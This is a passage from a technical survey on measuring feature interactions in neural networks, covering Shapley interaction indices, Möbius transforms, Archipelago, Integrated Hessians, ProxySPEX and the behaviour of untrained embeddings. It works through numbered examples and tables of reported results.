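For OR, switching on the second feature alone raises the average output from 0.75 to 1, so C is positive. For AND, having the second feature off lowers the average output from 0.25 to 0, so C is negative.

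Oh tested the method on eight simulated functions of eight features, and then on models trained on noisy data from those functions. On the functions themselves, it found the interacting pairs almost perfectly and gave no false interactions. On the trained models, the average share of true pairs among the top-ranked pairs was 0.86 for neural networks, 0.89 for random forests and 0.91 for boosted trees. Dedicated interaction measures, mainly Shapley interaction indices, scored between 0.91 and 0.95. Oh concludes that the method adds labels but does not improve detection.

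The labels on trained models agreed with those on the true functions in 95% of cases when the effects were averaged before the rules were applied. Labelling each reference separately and taking the majority gave only 42–52% agreement. Agreement also rose with τ, from 60–70% when τ was a hundredth of the output's standard deviation to 97% when it was a fifth. Part of that rise may come from more features falling below the threshold and being labelled "inactive" on both the true function and the trained model.

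Oh also applied the rules to Shapley values, with the total credit of all other features in place of C, and identified the type of interaction about as accurately as with the original way of computing the effects.

For a random forest that predicted medical insurance charges, the decomposition gave smoking an average standalone effect of about $18,800 among smokers. Its interaction with the other features changed sign at a body-mass index of 30, averaging +$7,198 for smokers at or above 30 and −$8,804 for those below. Smoking therefore raised the predicted charge by roughly $26,000 in the first group and $10,000 in the second, so the negative interaction means a smaller increase, not a decrease. The standalone effect lies between these totals because it averages over people with high and low indices. In a signed mean over all smokers, the positive and negative interactions would have partly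 cancelled, obscuring much of this pattern. The group at or above 30 contained only seven people, but smoking and body-mass index also had by far the strongest interaction of any pair of features.

The definition of a standalone effect can change such a result completely. *Beyond feature attribution* (Oh, 2026) reported almost no standalone effect of smoking for the same insurance data. According to the paper that introduces the six labels, that finding is an artefact of the rule used, which credited a feature with a standalone effect only if the feature alone made the model as accurate as all the features together. *Beyond feature attribution* also gives a pairwise formula with the opposite sign to the four-input difference. For 1 + 2a + 3b + 4ab at (1, 1), with references of 0, the formula gives 9 − 6 − 7 = −4 instead of 4, although the text interprets positive values as synergy. Testing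 the code on a known function like this one catches such errors.

### Estimating the error

For a fixed network, the main source of error in an average is the choice of inputs and references. Oh estimates the error due to references with a bootstrap, which draws 300 new sets of references from the original set, with replacement, and recomputes the label for each. The share of sets that give the most common label is a measure of confidence. It averaged 0.98 for correct labels and 0.78 for incorrect ones. To generalise to new inputs, an experimenter has to resample the inputs too.

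Halving the random variation in Oh's interaction estimate takes about four times as many references. Across six datasets and six kinds of model, the variation was about 25% of the feature's in-context effect with 10 references, 8% with 100 and 3% with 500.

A bootstrap interval applies only to the network under test. Kim and colleagues cite evidence that networks with the same architecture but different random starting points can give markedly different explanations. Claims about an architecture or training method therefore require several trained copies. Each copy counts as one independent case, so testing five networks with a thousand references each gives a sample size of five.

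Cui and colleagues estimate this kind of uncertainty with a Bayesian neural network, which has a probability distribution over its weights instead of one fixed set. They draw many sets of weights, compute the interaction for each, and call the interaction significant if the interval within two standard deviations of the mean across draws excludes zero. This criterion is weak when the interaction is measured by its mean absolute value, which can't be negative. Small accidental interactions can keep every draw above zero, so the interval may exclude zero even if the features do not interact in the data.

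Control networks show how large such accidental interactions are. Goldstein and colleagues construct them by fitting an additive model to the data, randomly shuffling its errors and adding them back to its predictions, then training the same kind of model as the original on these new values. Any interaction in the new model must then come from noise or the training method. They make 19 such models and mix their plots with the original model's plot. A viewer would have a 1 in 20 chance of picking out the original by luck.

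In a clinical trial of depression treatments, the real plot stood out from the controls, so the test gave clear evidence of an interaction. For the wine network, the real plot was easy to confuse with one of the controls, which means that a similar network could have learned comparable interactions from additive data. The wine network itself is still not additive, since its curves were plainly not parallel.

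A simpler control is to run the code on a function known to be additive, which should give differences of zero apart from rounding error. Another is to shuffle the outcomes among the rows before training. This destroys every relationship between features and outcome, so it shows how much interaction a network can learn from noise alone. But such a network may have much weaker separate effects than the real one, so training on additive data is the better control for interactions.

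Testing many pairs produces false alarms. With 50 features there are 1,225 pairs, and a 5% test would flag about 61 of them even if none interacted. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests, which makes weak interactions hard to detect. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure limits the expected share of false alarms among the flagged pairs, which suits a search for candidates. With 19 control networks, the experimenter can record the largest interaction in each. A pair in the real network that exceeds all 19 maxima is significant at the 5% level without further correction. If an earlier screen selected the pairs, the final test should use new inputs and references.

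Showing that a fixed network is not exactly additive requires no such correction, because one difference clearly larger than rounding error is enough. Corrections matter for claims about the data, other trained copies, or averages that the experimenter has only estimated.

### Showing that a network is nearly additive

Failing to find an interaction is weak evidence of additivity, because the test may have been too small. For example, if the estimated signed interaction at an input is 0.1, with a 95% interval from −0.9 to 1.1, the interval includes both zero and 1. Oh's procedure labels a feature "standalone" when the interval for D contains zero, so using too few references can produce this label even if there is a substantial interaction.

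To support additivity within a tolerance, the experimenter decides how large an interaction must be to matter, then shows that the true value is probably smaller. If the tolerance is 0.2, an interval from −0.05 to 0.15 supports the claim, but an interval from −0.1 to 0.3 is inconclusive because it includes values above 0.2. Signed means are unsuitable for a claim about the whole network because positive and negative interactions at different inputs can cancel.

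The mean square leads to a better test. If the features are independent, the mean square of D_i is four times the variance from all interactions that involve feature i. Adding these variances over the features counts each interaction at least twice, because it involves at least two features. The total variance from interactions is therefore at most

(mean square of D₁ + mean square of D₂ + … + mean square of D_d) / 8.

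This total is also the mean squared error of the best additive approximation to the network. In the first example, the bound is (3.16 + 3.16) / 8 = 0.79, which is exact because there are only two features. If an experimenter accepts a root-mean-square error of 0.1, the sum of the mean squares has to be below 8 × 0.01 = 0.08. The upper end of the sum's confidence interval should fall below that limit, not just the estimate. The experimenter has to draw each feature independently for this calculation, even if the features are correlated in the data, so the result also covers combinations that rarely or never occur.

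The same bound appears in sensitivity analysis, the study of how inputs contribute to variation in an output. *Assessing variable activity for Bayesian regression trees* (2020) describes the total-effects index, the share of the output's variance that involves a given feature, alone or in interactions. These shares add up to 1 only if the model is additive. In the first example they are 0.49 and 0.72, which add up to 1.21. The excess of 0.21 is the share due to the interaction. With interactions among three or more features, the excess is an upper limit on that share.

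The sum is also called the mean dimension. *Efficient estimation of the ANOVA mean dimension* (2020) estimates it for a neural network with ten classes, using the outputs before the softmax. The estimates ranged from 1.35 to 1.92 across classes and ways of sampling the inputs. Interactions therefore accounted for at most 35% of the variance at the lowest estimate and at most 92% at the highest, and the network was not purely additive in any case.

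The average can be small even when a few inputs have a large interaction. An interaction of 4 that affects one input in 10,000 adds only about 0.04 to the root-mean-square error. To bound how often this happens, an experimenter can count the differences that exceed the tolerance. If none do in N independent choices of input and reference, then with 95% confidence the true share of choices that exceed it is below about 3/N, or one in a thousand when N is 3,000.

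## Testing more than two features at once

The four-input difference for a pair can depend on the values of the other features. For example, a three-way AND outputs 1 only if a, b and c are all 1. If 0 is the blank, the difference for a and b is 0 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 0 when c is blank, and 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1 when c = 1. The other two pairs behave the same way, so an experimenter who tests every pair with the third feature blank finds no interaction, even though the rule consists entirely of a three-way interaction.

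### The alternating sum over all subsets

Let v(S) be the output when the features in the set S have their input values and all others have their reference values. The Möbius transform gives every set S the number

m(S) = Σ (−1)^(|S| − |T|) v(T),

where the sum runs over all subsets T of S, including the empty set ∅ and S itself, and |S| is the number of features in S. For a single feature, this is the standalone effect v(a) − v(∅). For a pair, it is the four-input difference with all other features at their references. For a trio, it is

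m(abc) = v(abc) − v(ab) − v(ac) − v(bc) + v(a) + v(b) + v(c) − v(∅).

The three-way interaction between a, b and c can be rewritten as the four-input difference for a and b with c present, minus the same difference with c absent. For the three-way AND, this is 1 − 0 = 1.

Adding up m(T) over all subsets T of S gives v(S). The network is therefore additive on these inputs exactly when m(S) is zero for every set S of two or more features. If the features are 0 or 1 and the references are 0, the values m(S) are the coefficients of a polynomial, which for the three-way AND is abc.

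Three-bit parity, which outputs 1 when an odd number of features are on, has more terms. With one feature on the output is 1, so each single feature has coefficient 1. With two on the output is 0, so each pair needs −2 to cancel 1 + 1. With three on the output is 1, but the terms so far give 3 − 6 = −3, so the trio needs 4. Parity is therefore

a + b + c − 2ab − 2ac − 2bc + 4abc.

The four-input difference for a and b is −2 when c is 0 and 2 when c is 1. The average over both values of c is zero, even though a and b interact strongly at each value.

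The full transform needs 2ⁿ inputs for n features, which is 1,024 for 10, about a million for 20 and about a billion for 30. Stopping at pairs takes only 211 inputs for 20 features, but misses the three-way AND. Without further assumptions, testing fewer than all 2ⁿ inputs can't prove that a rule is exactly additive. Changing an additive rule's output on just one input makes the rule non-additive, and only a test that includes that input can detect the change.

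### Interaction indices

An interaction index summarises the many terms by giving each pair of features one number. In the three best-known indices, this number is a weighted average of the pair's four-input differences over different contexts, where a context is the set of other features present. Each index weights the contexts differently.

The Shapley interaction index gives every context size the same total weight. For the three-way AND, the interaction between a and b is 0 when c is absent and 1 when c is present. These two contexts count equally, so the pair gets (0 + 1)/2 = 0.5, as do the other two pairs.

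*The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index* (Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal, 2019) proposes putting the features in a random order and computing the difference for a pair when the only other features present are those that come before both its members. With three features, c comes first a third of the time, so each pair gets 1/3. This second-order version reports single features and pairs, and gives each single feature its standalone effect.

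*Faith-Shap* (Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar, 2022) instead fits a polynomial with only single and pair terms to all 2ⁿ outputs, using weighted least squares and requiring an exact fit when no features or all features are present. For the three-way AND, each pair gets 0.5 and each single feature gets −1/6.

| | Three-way AND: single | Three-way AND: pair | Parity: single | Parity: pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
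| Möbius transform | 0 | 0 | 1 | −2 |
| Shapley interaction index | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Shapley-Taylor index, second order | 0 | 1/3 | 1 | −2/3 |
| Faith-Shap, second order | −1/6 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 0 |

All three indices meet three requirements. The index of a sum of functions is the sum of their indices, interchangeable features get equal scores, and a feature that never affects the output has no interactions. Many indices meet these requirements, so each proposal adds further conditions to single out a single index.

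The Shapley interaction index adds a recursive requirement. The interaction of a and b must equal the Shapley value of a, its average contribution, when b is always present, minus its Shapley value when b is always absent. As a result, the index does not satisfy efficiency, the requirement that all reported scores add up to the total change in output. For the three-way AND, the scores of the three pairs add up to 1.5, although the output rises by only 1. Dhamdhere and colleagues show that this excess grows with the number of interacting features, with the pair scores for a product of n features adding up to n/2.

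The Shapley-Taylor index requires efficiency and assigns the joint effect of a large set entirely to subsets of the largest size reported. The three pairs therefore share the 1 from the three-way AND, and by symmetry each gets 1/3.

Faith-Shap keeps efficiency but requires the best fit instead of the rule about large sets, which explains the odd-looking −1/6. The correct output is 0 with either one or two features present. Faith-Shap's polynomial gives −1/6 with one feature and 1/6 with two, while the Shapley-Taylor scores give 0 and 1/3, a larger maximum error.

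Tsai and colleagues illustrate their objection to the Shapley-Taylor index with a job for 11 people. One person alone produces nothing, while a group of two or more produces 1 unit per member, minus 0.2 for every pair because people sometimes fail to cooperate. All 11 people form 55 pairs, so together they produce 11 − 0.2 × 55 = 0. The second-order Shapley-Taylor index gives zero to every person and every pair, because each person's score depends only on what that person produces alone, and the pairs must then share a total of zero. Faith-Shap gives each person 0.95 and each pair −0.191, which is much closer to how the group works.

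Each of these indices can therefore be zero for every pair even when the rule is not additive. This happens to the Shapley interaction index and Faith-Shap with parity, and to the Shapley-Taylor index with the 11 workers. A nonzero score for any pair shows that the rule is not additive, since an average can be nonzero only if some difference is, but zeros for every pair do not show that it is additive. The mean square of the differences avoids this problem.

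### Why Shapley values leave the question open

The ordinary Shapley value of a feature is the average change in output from adding that feature when the experimenter adds all the features one by one in random order. *Tractable Shapley Values and Interactions via Tensor Networks* (Heidari, Li and Rabusseau, 2026) gives the Shapley value of feature i as the sum of m(S)/|S| over all sets S that contain i, so each joint effect m(S) is split equally among the features in S.

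At the input (1, 1, 1), the three-way AND, parity, and the rule (a + b + c)/3 all give each feature a Shapley value of 1/3, although only the last rule is additive. For parity, the calculation is 1 − 2/2 − 2/2 + 4/3 = 1/3.

The values add up to the total change in output for every network, so their sum is not evidence that a particular network adds its features. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, point out that such a property is a theorem about the method.

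A feature can get a Shapley value of zero even if the network uses it. For exclusive-or, a + b − 2ab, each feature gets 1 − 2/2 = 0. *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values* (2026) saves computation by dropping terms that cannot affect Shapley values. It uses a Fourier expansion, a polynomial in which each feature counts as −1 or 1 instead of 0 or 1, and drops all products of an even number of features. In this expansion, exclusive-or is a constant plus one such product, of two features.

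Comparing Shapley values across inputs reveals some interactions. With a fixed reference, a feature's Shapley value in an additive network depends only on its own input value. In three-input parity, feature a equals 1 at both (1, 1, 1) and (1, 0, 0), but its Shapley value is 1/3 at the first input and 1 at the second, so the rule cannot be additive.

### Archipelago and Integrated Hessians

Two methods from 2020 try to find interactions without running the network on all 2ⁿ inputs. Archipelago, by Tsang and colleagues, works in three steps:

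1. For every pair, it computes the four-input difference twice, once with all other features present and once with all of them at the baseline, and averages the squares.
2. It selects the strongest pairs and merges those that share a feature, so that "a with b" and "b with c" become the set {a, b, c}.
3. It scores each set by the output with only that set present, minus the output at the baseline.

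With 40 features, the first step needs 1,642 different inputs instead of about a trillion. It detects the three-way AND because the third feature is present in one of the two contexts, and it detects parity because squaring removes the signs. But it only uses inputs with at most two features present or at most two absent. A network with six features might produce an unusual output only when a, b and c are present and the other three are absent, and Archipelago would never test that input. Tsang and colleagues assume that such mixed interactions among more than three features do not occur. They reason that a meaningless blank should not combine with real words in any special way, but missingness bias is a reason to doubt this.

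On four artificial functions of 40 features, Archipelago ranked the interacting pairs perfectly, while the Shapley interaction and Shapley-Taylor indices did no better than chance on three of them. But the functions contained the kinds of interaction that Archipelago's two contexts can detect. Tsang and colleagues also compared the third step's scores for phrases, using the language model BERT, with human sentiment labels and found a correlation of 0.84. This is weaker evidence about interactions because the third step's scores include the features' separate effects. For example, the pair scores 9 for 1 + 2a + 3b + 4ab, but it still scores 5 for 1 + 2a + 3b, which has no interaction.

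Integrated Hessians, by Janizek and colleagues, uses derivatives and builds on Integrated Gradients. To compute the credit for feature i at an input, Integrated Gradients averages the slope of the output in feature i along a straight line from a baseline to the input, then multiplies that average by the change in feature i. Because this credit is a function of the input, Janizek and colleagues apply the same procedure to it for feature j. The result measures how much feature j contributed to the credit for feature i. In networks with ReLU units, the method requires the smoothing described earlier.

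For the product ab at (1, 1) with a baseline of 0, Integrated Gradients gives each feature 1/2. The second round of Integrated Hessians splits each half again, giving 1/4 to a alone, 1/4 to b alone, and 1/4 to the pair in each of the two orders. The four-input difference attributes the whole output of 1 to the interaction. Scores from the two methods are therefore not comparable in size, and a feature can have a positive "main effect" in Integrated Hessians even if it has no effect alone.

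The method's main advantage was speed on large inputs, because a graphics processor can compute many second derivatives in parallel. When Janizek and colleagues used it to explain 1,000 predictions of a five-layer network, the method was slower than the other methods with five features but scaled better. They estimated that with 500 features, even a rough sampled version of the Shapley interaction index would take 1,000 hours.

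### Recovering the rules of a formal grammar

Jumelet and Zuidema tested these methods on networks whose task depends on known rules. Besides the nested brackets described earlier, they used an even simpler language, in which a string is correct if its first two symbols are identical. The remaining symbols are random. They made incorrect strings by changing one of the first two symbols. The network again reached perfect accuracy, so it must combine the first two symbols and can ignore the others.

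The table gives the average rank of the known pairs, where 1 is perfect and about 0.5 is chance. For the identity rule, Jumelet and Zuidema sampled baselines from either correct or incorrect strings, and the table shows the better of the two results. "Group ablation" is the change in output when the experimenter removes both features.

| Method | Identity rule, zeros | Identity rule, sampled strings | Brackets, zeros | Brackets, other bracket type |
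|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group ablation | 0.49 | 1.00 | 0.68 | 1.00 |
| Archipelago | 0.30 | 1.00 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| Shapley interaction index | 0.70 | 1.00 | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| Shapley-Taylor index | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.58 | 1.00 |
| Integrated Hessians | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.59 | 0.84 |

The baseline mattered at least as much as the method. No method reliably recovered either rule with a baseline of zeros, but every method recovered the identity rule when the baseline used suitable sampled strings. Which strings were suitable depended on the method. Archipelago scored 1.00 with incorrect strings and 0.24 with correct ones, while Integrated Hessians scored 0.31 with incorrect ones and 1.00 with correct ones. As with the brackets, choosing suitable strings required knowing the rule.

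Jumelet and Zuidema's conclusion that Archipelago and Integrated Hessians consistently fail is too harsh for the identity rule, but Archipelago did fail on the brackets with every baseline. Its merging step may be the cause. In the string "()()", with the other bracket type as the reference, the four-input difference is 2 for a bracket and its partner and 1 for brackets from different pairs, which also interact because the string is correct only if both pairs match. Merging all overlapping interactions would put the four brackets into one set and lose the information about which belong together.

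Group ablation succeeds on this kind of test, but a method can find the right pairs without measuring interaction, because removing two features together also changes the output of an additive network. Conditional sampling scored 0.99 on the brackets with both Shapley-based indices, but partner brackets are correlated in the data, which could have contributed to these scores.

On RoBERTa, the larger model that judges English sentences, group ablation with padding tokens agreed best with the grammatical analysis, scoring 0.76. Integrated Hessians was close to chance, scoring 0.58 with zeros and 0.52 with padding. Jumelet and Zuidema had to limit the sentences to 14 words to compute the Shapley-based indices exactly, which still takes up to 16,384 masked versions of each sentence.

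### Searching for a few interactions in large inputs

Methods from 2025 and 2026 handle hundreds of features by assuming that only a few of the 2ⁿ possible terms matter. Some evidence from language models supports this assumption. *Cross-LLM Consistency in Inference* (2026) reports that an input usually yields 50 to 150 interactions of noticeable size. In *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026), the largest 3–5% of interactions closely reproduced a model's outputs on all 2ⁿ masked versions of an input. Checking every masked version is possible only for small n, so applying the result to long documents is an extrapolation.

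In *ProxySPEX*, Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) mask many random subsets of the input and record the model's output for each. They fit boosted decision trees to predict the output from the mask, convert the trees into a Fourier expansion, and keep the largest terms. About 200 terms were enough to match the full expansion's accuracy on a sentiment task and an image-captioning task.

This approach relies on three assumptions: few terms are large, the large ones involve few features, and they form a hierarchy, so that an important trio usually contains important pairs and single features. In samples from the same two tasks, more than 80% of the terms made by removing one feature from an important term were also important. The hierarchy helps because a decision tree chooses one split at a time. An earlier method, SPEX, used the first two assumptions and handled inputs with up to about 1,000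 features, but it needed around 20,000 runs for an input with 100 features. ProxySPEX matched its accuracy with about a tenth as many runs.

Butler and colleagues tested ProxySPEX on film reviews and reading passages of 256 to 512 words, on documents of 64 to 128 sentences, and on captioned images with 60 to 85 patches and words. They used at most about 37,000 runs for a 512-word input.

They also fitted an additive model to the same outputs using the LASSO, a form of linear regression that sets many coefficients to zero. ProxySPEX predicted the outputs for new masks about 15–25% better than the additive model did. With more masks, ProxySPEX kept improving but the additive model stopped, as expected if the language models combine words jointly. But random masks hide about half of the words, so some of these interactions may come from the models' response to heavily masked text.

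The hierarchy assumption excludes interactions like parity. If the output depends on the parity of three words among 500, masking any one or two of them leaves the average output at 0.5. These averages give no basis for choosing the right first split, so a tree will probably miss the interaction. The three-way AND is easier to find because masking any one of its features lowers the average output.

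The terms in ProxySPEX also describe the trees, which may differ from the network. *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (Thies, Baniecki and colleagues, 2026) introduces ProxySHAP to address this. ProxySHAP computes interaction indices exactly for the fitted trees, then estimates the interactions in the trees' errors and adds them as a correction. Across 54 datasets, some with thousands of features, it was more accurate than ProxySPEX.

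The correction adds noise, which grows quickly with the number of features and the size of the interactions. Thies and colleagues recommend it mainly for fewer than 30 features, so results for larger inputs still depend mostly on how well the trees approximate the network. Directly checking a reported interaction, even among three features, takes only eight runs of the original network in a given context.

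Tensor methods instead assume that the 2ⁿ outputs, arranged as a table with n dimensions, can be written compactly. A tensor train does this by working through the features in order and passing only a few numbers from each to the next. It can represent parity compactly because it only needs to pass on whether the count so far is odd or even. Hasegawa and Okada (2025), in *Interaction Tensor SHAP*, prove that the Shapley-Taylor index can be computed efficiently when the outputs are written as a tensor train. They also prove that the problem is #P-hard for tensor networks in general, which makes an efficient method very unlikely.

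A trained network isn't in tensor form, so Heidari and colleagues fit a tensor model to its outputs near a chosen input. On real data with eight to ten features, this took about 250 runs of the network. For a diabetes dataset, they compared the results with exact values using cosine similarity, where 1 means that two lists of scores are proportional. The similarity was 0.99 for single features, 0.64 for pairs and only 0.14 for trios. A sampling method with 1,000 runs did about as badly on pairs and trios. The tensor method also worked on artificial functions with 50 and 100 features, but only a tenth of those features affected the output. That test also measured only how well the method identified which features mattered, not which ones interacted.

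*TT-FSI* (Kim and Lee, 2026) avoids assumptions about the network by applying the tensor train to the Faith-Shap formula instead. The method computed exact scores for 20 features in under ten seconds. It still needs all 1,048,576 network outputs first, and for a large network, producing them remains the slowest step.

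## Probing with values and combinations the network never saw in training

A network returns an output for any input it can process, even one unlike anything in its training data. Suppose again that the training images contain red circles, blue circles and red squares. These images alone don't determine how the network responds to a green circle or a blue square, so an experimenter needs to know what else determines the response.

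### Unseen values

Suppose a network receives colour as a one-hot block. The gradient for a weight from a unit in this block is the unit's value multiplied by a factor that depends on the rest of the network. If green never occurs in training, the green unit is 0 in every example, so the gradient is always 0 and the weights from that unit keep their random starting values.

Marcus (2003) gave a well-known example of the problem. The training data pair binary strings with outputs, and the last digit is always 0. Most people answer 1111 when given the new input 1111. A standard network has no trained weights from the last input unit, and the correct answer for its last output unit has always been 0. *Which Learning Algorithms Can Generalize Identity-Based Rules to Novel Inputs?* (2016) tested networks on two-letter words that were well formed if both letters were the same. A network with one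 hidden layer gave AA a score near 1, but gave YY and ZZ, whose letters were new, about 0.3.

More data of the same kind does not help. Bhattacharjee, Farazi and colleagues (2026) prove in *Spec2Weights* that, under several common training methods, the weights from an input that is never active in training end at their starting values multiplied by a number that depends only on the optimiser's settings. They trained a network to give the day of the week for dates from 1900 to 2099, with one-hot units for the century digits. On dates in other centuries, it was right 6.7–15.4% of the time, compared with 14.3% for guessing. When a single number encoded the century instead, training did change the relevant weights, but accuracy was only 0.6–2.9%. Two centuries of dates do not determine the calendar for other centuries, however the century is encoded.

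Weight decay shrinks every weight slightly at each training step, including the unused ones. With a learning rate of 0.0004 and a decay setting of 0.1, each step multiplies the unused weights by 0.99996, so less than 2% of their starting size remains after 100,000 steps. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Zero Token Embeddings Silently Stall Training in Gated Sequence Models*, found this effect in released language models, which represent each token (a word or part of a word) by a vector called an embedding. In OLMoE-1B-7B, 251 tokens had embeddings of almost zero length, most of them around 3 × 10⁻¹², and none of these tokens appeared in a sample of 364 million tokens from the training data.

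Such a token behaves much like a zero-vector blank and carries the same risk of an arbitrary response as an all-zero block. But a moderately shrunken vector may not act like a blank, because many language models rescale each vector before processing it. They divide it by √(m + ε), where m is the mean of its squared components and ε is a small constant such as 10⁻⁶. A vector with a typical component size of 0.01 comes out at 0.995, almost as if it had never shrunk, while one with a typical size of 0.00001 comes out at 0.01. Even a token that starts near zero can pick up information from earlier words through attention, the part of a transformer that combines information across positions.

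### Exceptions to untrained weights

Some language models use the same vectors for input and output. To predict the next token, they compare an internal vector with every token's embedding. Training lowers the score of every incorrect token, so even unseen tokens receive gradients. Liu and colleagues found near-zero embeddings for some tokens that tokenizing text can produce. These appeared in 67 of 190 models with separate input and output vectors, but in none of 101 models with shared vectors.

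Shared vectors of unseen tokens are not random either. Training pushes them all in a similar direction, which helps the model give very low scores to tokens that are never correct (Land and Bartolo, 2024, *Fishing for Magikarp*). *To See the Unseen* (Lazić, Fowl and colleagues, 2026) proves that under gradient descent with weight decay, any two of these vectors move closer together once the model fits its training data well enough. Google's Gemma 3 models reserve 99 unused tokens. In the 1-billion-parameter model, the smallest the team tested, the average cosine similarity between these tokens' embeddings was 0.78, compared with 0.09 for ordinary tokens. In the 27-billion-parameter model, it was 0.24, compared with 0.01.

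Sharing weights across inputs can also let a network apply what it learned to an unseen value. *Generalisation in Neural Networks Does not Require Feature Overlap* (2021) used convolutional networks, which transferred a rule to digit positions that had never been active. These networks apply the same filter at every position, so an input at a new position still passes through trained weights. In *When can transformers reason with abstract symbols?*, Boix-Adserà, Saremi and colleagues (2023) prove that, with enough training data, transformers can learn many tasks about relations between symbols and perform them on new symbols, while fully connected networks fail.

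How a model trains its embeddings can determine the outcome of a test with unseen inputs. Lazić and colleagues trained 10-layer transformers on logic problems such as "If A then B", leaving 100 symbols out of training to use in tests. The standard model failed on problems with even one new symbol. A version that had a mechanism for copying symbols and was trained on a large variety of them could handle one new symbol, but not problems in which every symbol was new. When they froze the embeddings at their random starting values, which kept the new symbols easy to tell apart, the models could solve those problems too.

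The experimenter should also check that the network never saw the value in training. Land and Bartolo found that mask tokens, which one would expect to be untrained, often seemed to have occurred in training, probably because code and tutorials mention them. They detect untrained tokens by the length of the input embedding in models with separate input and output embeddings, and by similarity to known unused tokens in models that share one set of embeddings for both. In OLMo, a language model with public training data, both measures closely tracked how often each token occurred in that data.

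### Averaging over several unseen values

The network's response to one unseen value depends on that value's random weights. For example, let the output be ReLU(s + v), where s is 0 for a circle and 1 for a square, and v is 0 for red and 1 for blue. The four outputs are 0, 1, 1 and 2, so the network is additive on these colours. For green, which the network never saw in training, v is a random number.

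| v for green | Effect of shape with green | Effect of shape with red | Four-input difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| −0.4 | 0.6 | 1 | −0.4 |
| −1.5 | 0 | 1 | −1 |

An experimenter who tests a single unseen colour could get any of these results. If v comes from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the average effect of shape is 0.68 and the average difference is −0.32. Averaging removes the dependence on a single draw, but a difference remains because some values of v push the sum below zero, where the ReLU is flat. No training image did that, so the difference is not evidence that the network combines red and blue with shape jointly.

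Even with only one unseen colour, the experimenter can get many draws by repeatedly replacing the weights from the green unit with new random values from the starting distribution, shrunk by the same factor as the originals if training used weight decay. This doesn't change the output for any training image, because those weights were always multiplied by zero. The experimenter should average the differences rather than the vectors, because independent random vectors average to nearly zero, and running the network on their average would be another test with a blank.

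When embeddings are shared with the output layer, averaging works less well because the unseen vectors have a component in common. The average of n vectors of length 1, with an average cosine similarity of ρ, has length

√((1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n).

For 99 unrelated vectors this is 0.10. With the similarities that Lazić and colleagues measured in Gemma 3, it is 0.88 for the smallest model and 0.50 for the largest. An average over the 99 unused tokens would therefore contain much of the model's response to their common direction. Comparing the result with the result for random vectors of the same length would show how much that direction matters.

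### New pairs of familiar values

Both values in a blue square appeared in training, so this test avoids the problem of untrained weights. However, many networks respond additively to new pairs whatever rule they were trained on. Lippl and Stachenfeld prove this for a class of kernel models, which make predictions from similarity to the training examples. A neural network behaves like a kernel model if training changes only its last layer, or if it is so wide that its hidden features hardly change.

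A kernel model gives each training example a coefficient. To make a prediction, it multiplies each coefficient by the similarity between its example and the new input, then adds the results. The theorem assumes that similarity depends only on how many feature values two inputs share. With two features, the similarity is K₀ if the inputs share no values, K₁ if they share one and K₂ if they share both.

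No training example shares both values with a new pair. Its prediction is therefore

K₀ × (sum of all coefficients) + (K₁ − K₀) × (sum for examples with the same first value) + (K₁ − K₀) × (sum for examples with the same second value).

The first term is a constant, and each of the others depends on only one feature. A trained pair has one more term, f₁₂, which is its own coefficient multiplied by K₂ − 2K₁ + K₀. This term lets the model fit any training data exactly. Apart from the constant, the output is f₁ + f₂ + f₁₂ on trained pairs but only f₁ + f₂ on new pairs.

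Three different tasks each give the outputs 0, 1 and 1 for the inputs (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the experimenter holds out (1, 1) from training.

| Task | Correct output for (1, 1) | Model's output if it memorises nothing | Model's output if 0.2 of each trained 1 is memorised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 2 | 2 | 1.6 |
| OR | 1 | 2 | 1.6 |
| Exclusive-or | 0 | 2 | 1.6 |

The tasks have the same training data, so a model trained on that data cannot distinguish between them. Its output of 2 gives a four-input difference of 0 even for exclusive-or. An additive response to a new pair is therefore no evidence that the model fitted its trained pairs additively. In *A mathematical theory of balancing relational generalization and memorization* (2026), for example, models learn which of two items ranks higher, and some of the training pairs contradict the overall order. With a suitable mixture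 of additive and joint terms, a model can memorise these exceptions and still rank all the new pairs correctly.

An experimenter can also make the opposite error and find an interaction when the task might be plain addition. In the last column of the table, each trained output of 1 is assumed to consist of 0.8 from f₁ or f₂ and 0.2 from f₁₂, and the input (0, 0) is assumed to have no memorised part. The output for (1, 1) is then 0.8 + 0.8 = 1.6, and the four-input difference is 1.6 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −0.4. In general, the difference for the new pair is f₁₂(0, 0) − f₁₂(1, 0) − f₁₂(0, 1), so it measures what the model memorised about the other three inputs.

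### Memorisation leak

Lippl and Stachenfeld call this distortion a memorisation leak. Gradient descent tends to find the solution with the smallest weights, and fitting the training data with f₁, f₂ and f₁₂ together usually needs smaller weights than fitting it with f₁ and f₂ alone.

They calculate its size for a task in which each feature has a hidden value from −4 to 4 and the correct output is the sum. The training set contains every pair in which at least one feature has a value from a chosen set, such as the single value 0. On new pairs, the model returns the correct sum multiplied by

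m = pS / (1 + (p − 2)S).

Here p is the number of values in the chosen set, and S is the share of the model's internal representation that encodes each of the two features separately. The remaining 1 − 2S encodes pairs. If S is 0.5, nothing encodes pairs and m is 1. If S is 0.4 and the chosen set contains only 0, m is 0.4 / 0.6 = 2/3, so the model returns 4 for 3 + 3. The four-input difference with references of 0 is then 4 − 3 − 3 + 0 = −2. If S stays at 0.4 but the chosen set has three values, m rises to 0.86.

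In this theory, the leak gets worse with depth. As a ReLU network with random weights gets deeper, its last hidden layer encodes whole combinations more strongly. In the limit of infinite depth, it encodes only these combinations, and a model that reads out that layer is a lookup table.

### Shortcut bias

With three features, the model can also use terms for pairs of values that occurred together in training. Lippl and Stachenfeld call this conjunction-wise additivity. It allows the model to learn some joint rules, such as the task in which a context signal determines which of two features decides the answer. If training included each context with each feature value, one set of pair terms can give the answer in context 1 and another set in context 2. The model can then respond correctly to a new combination of the two features.

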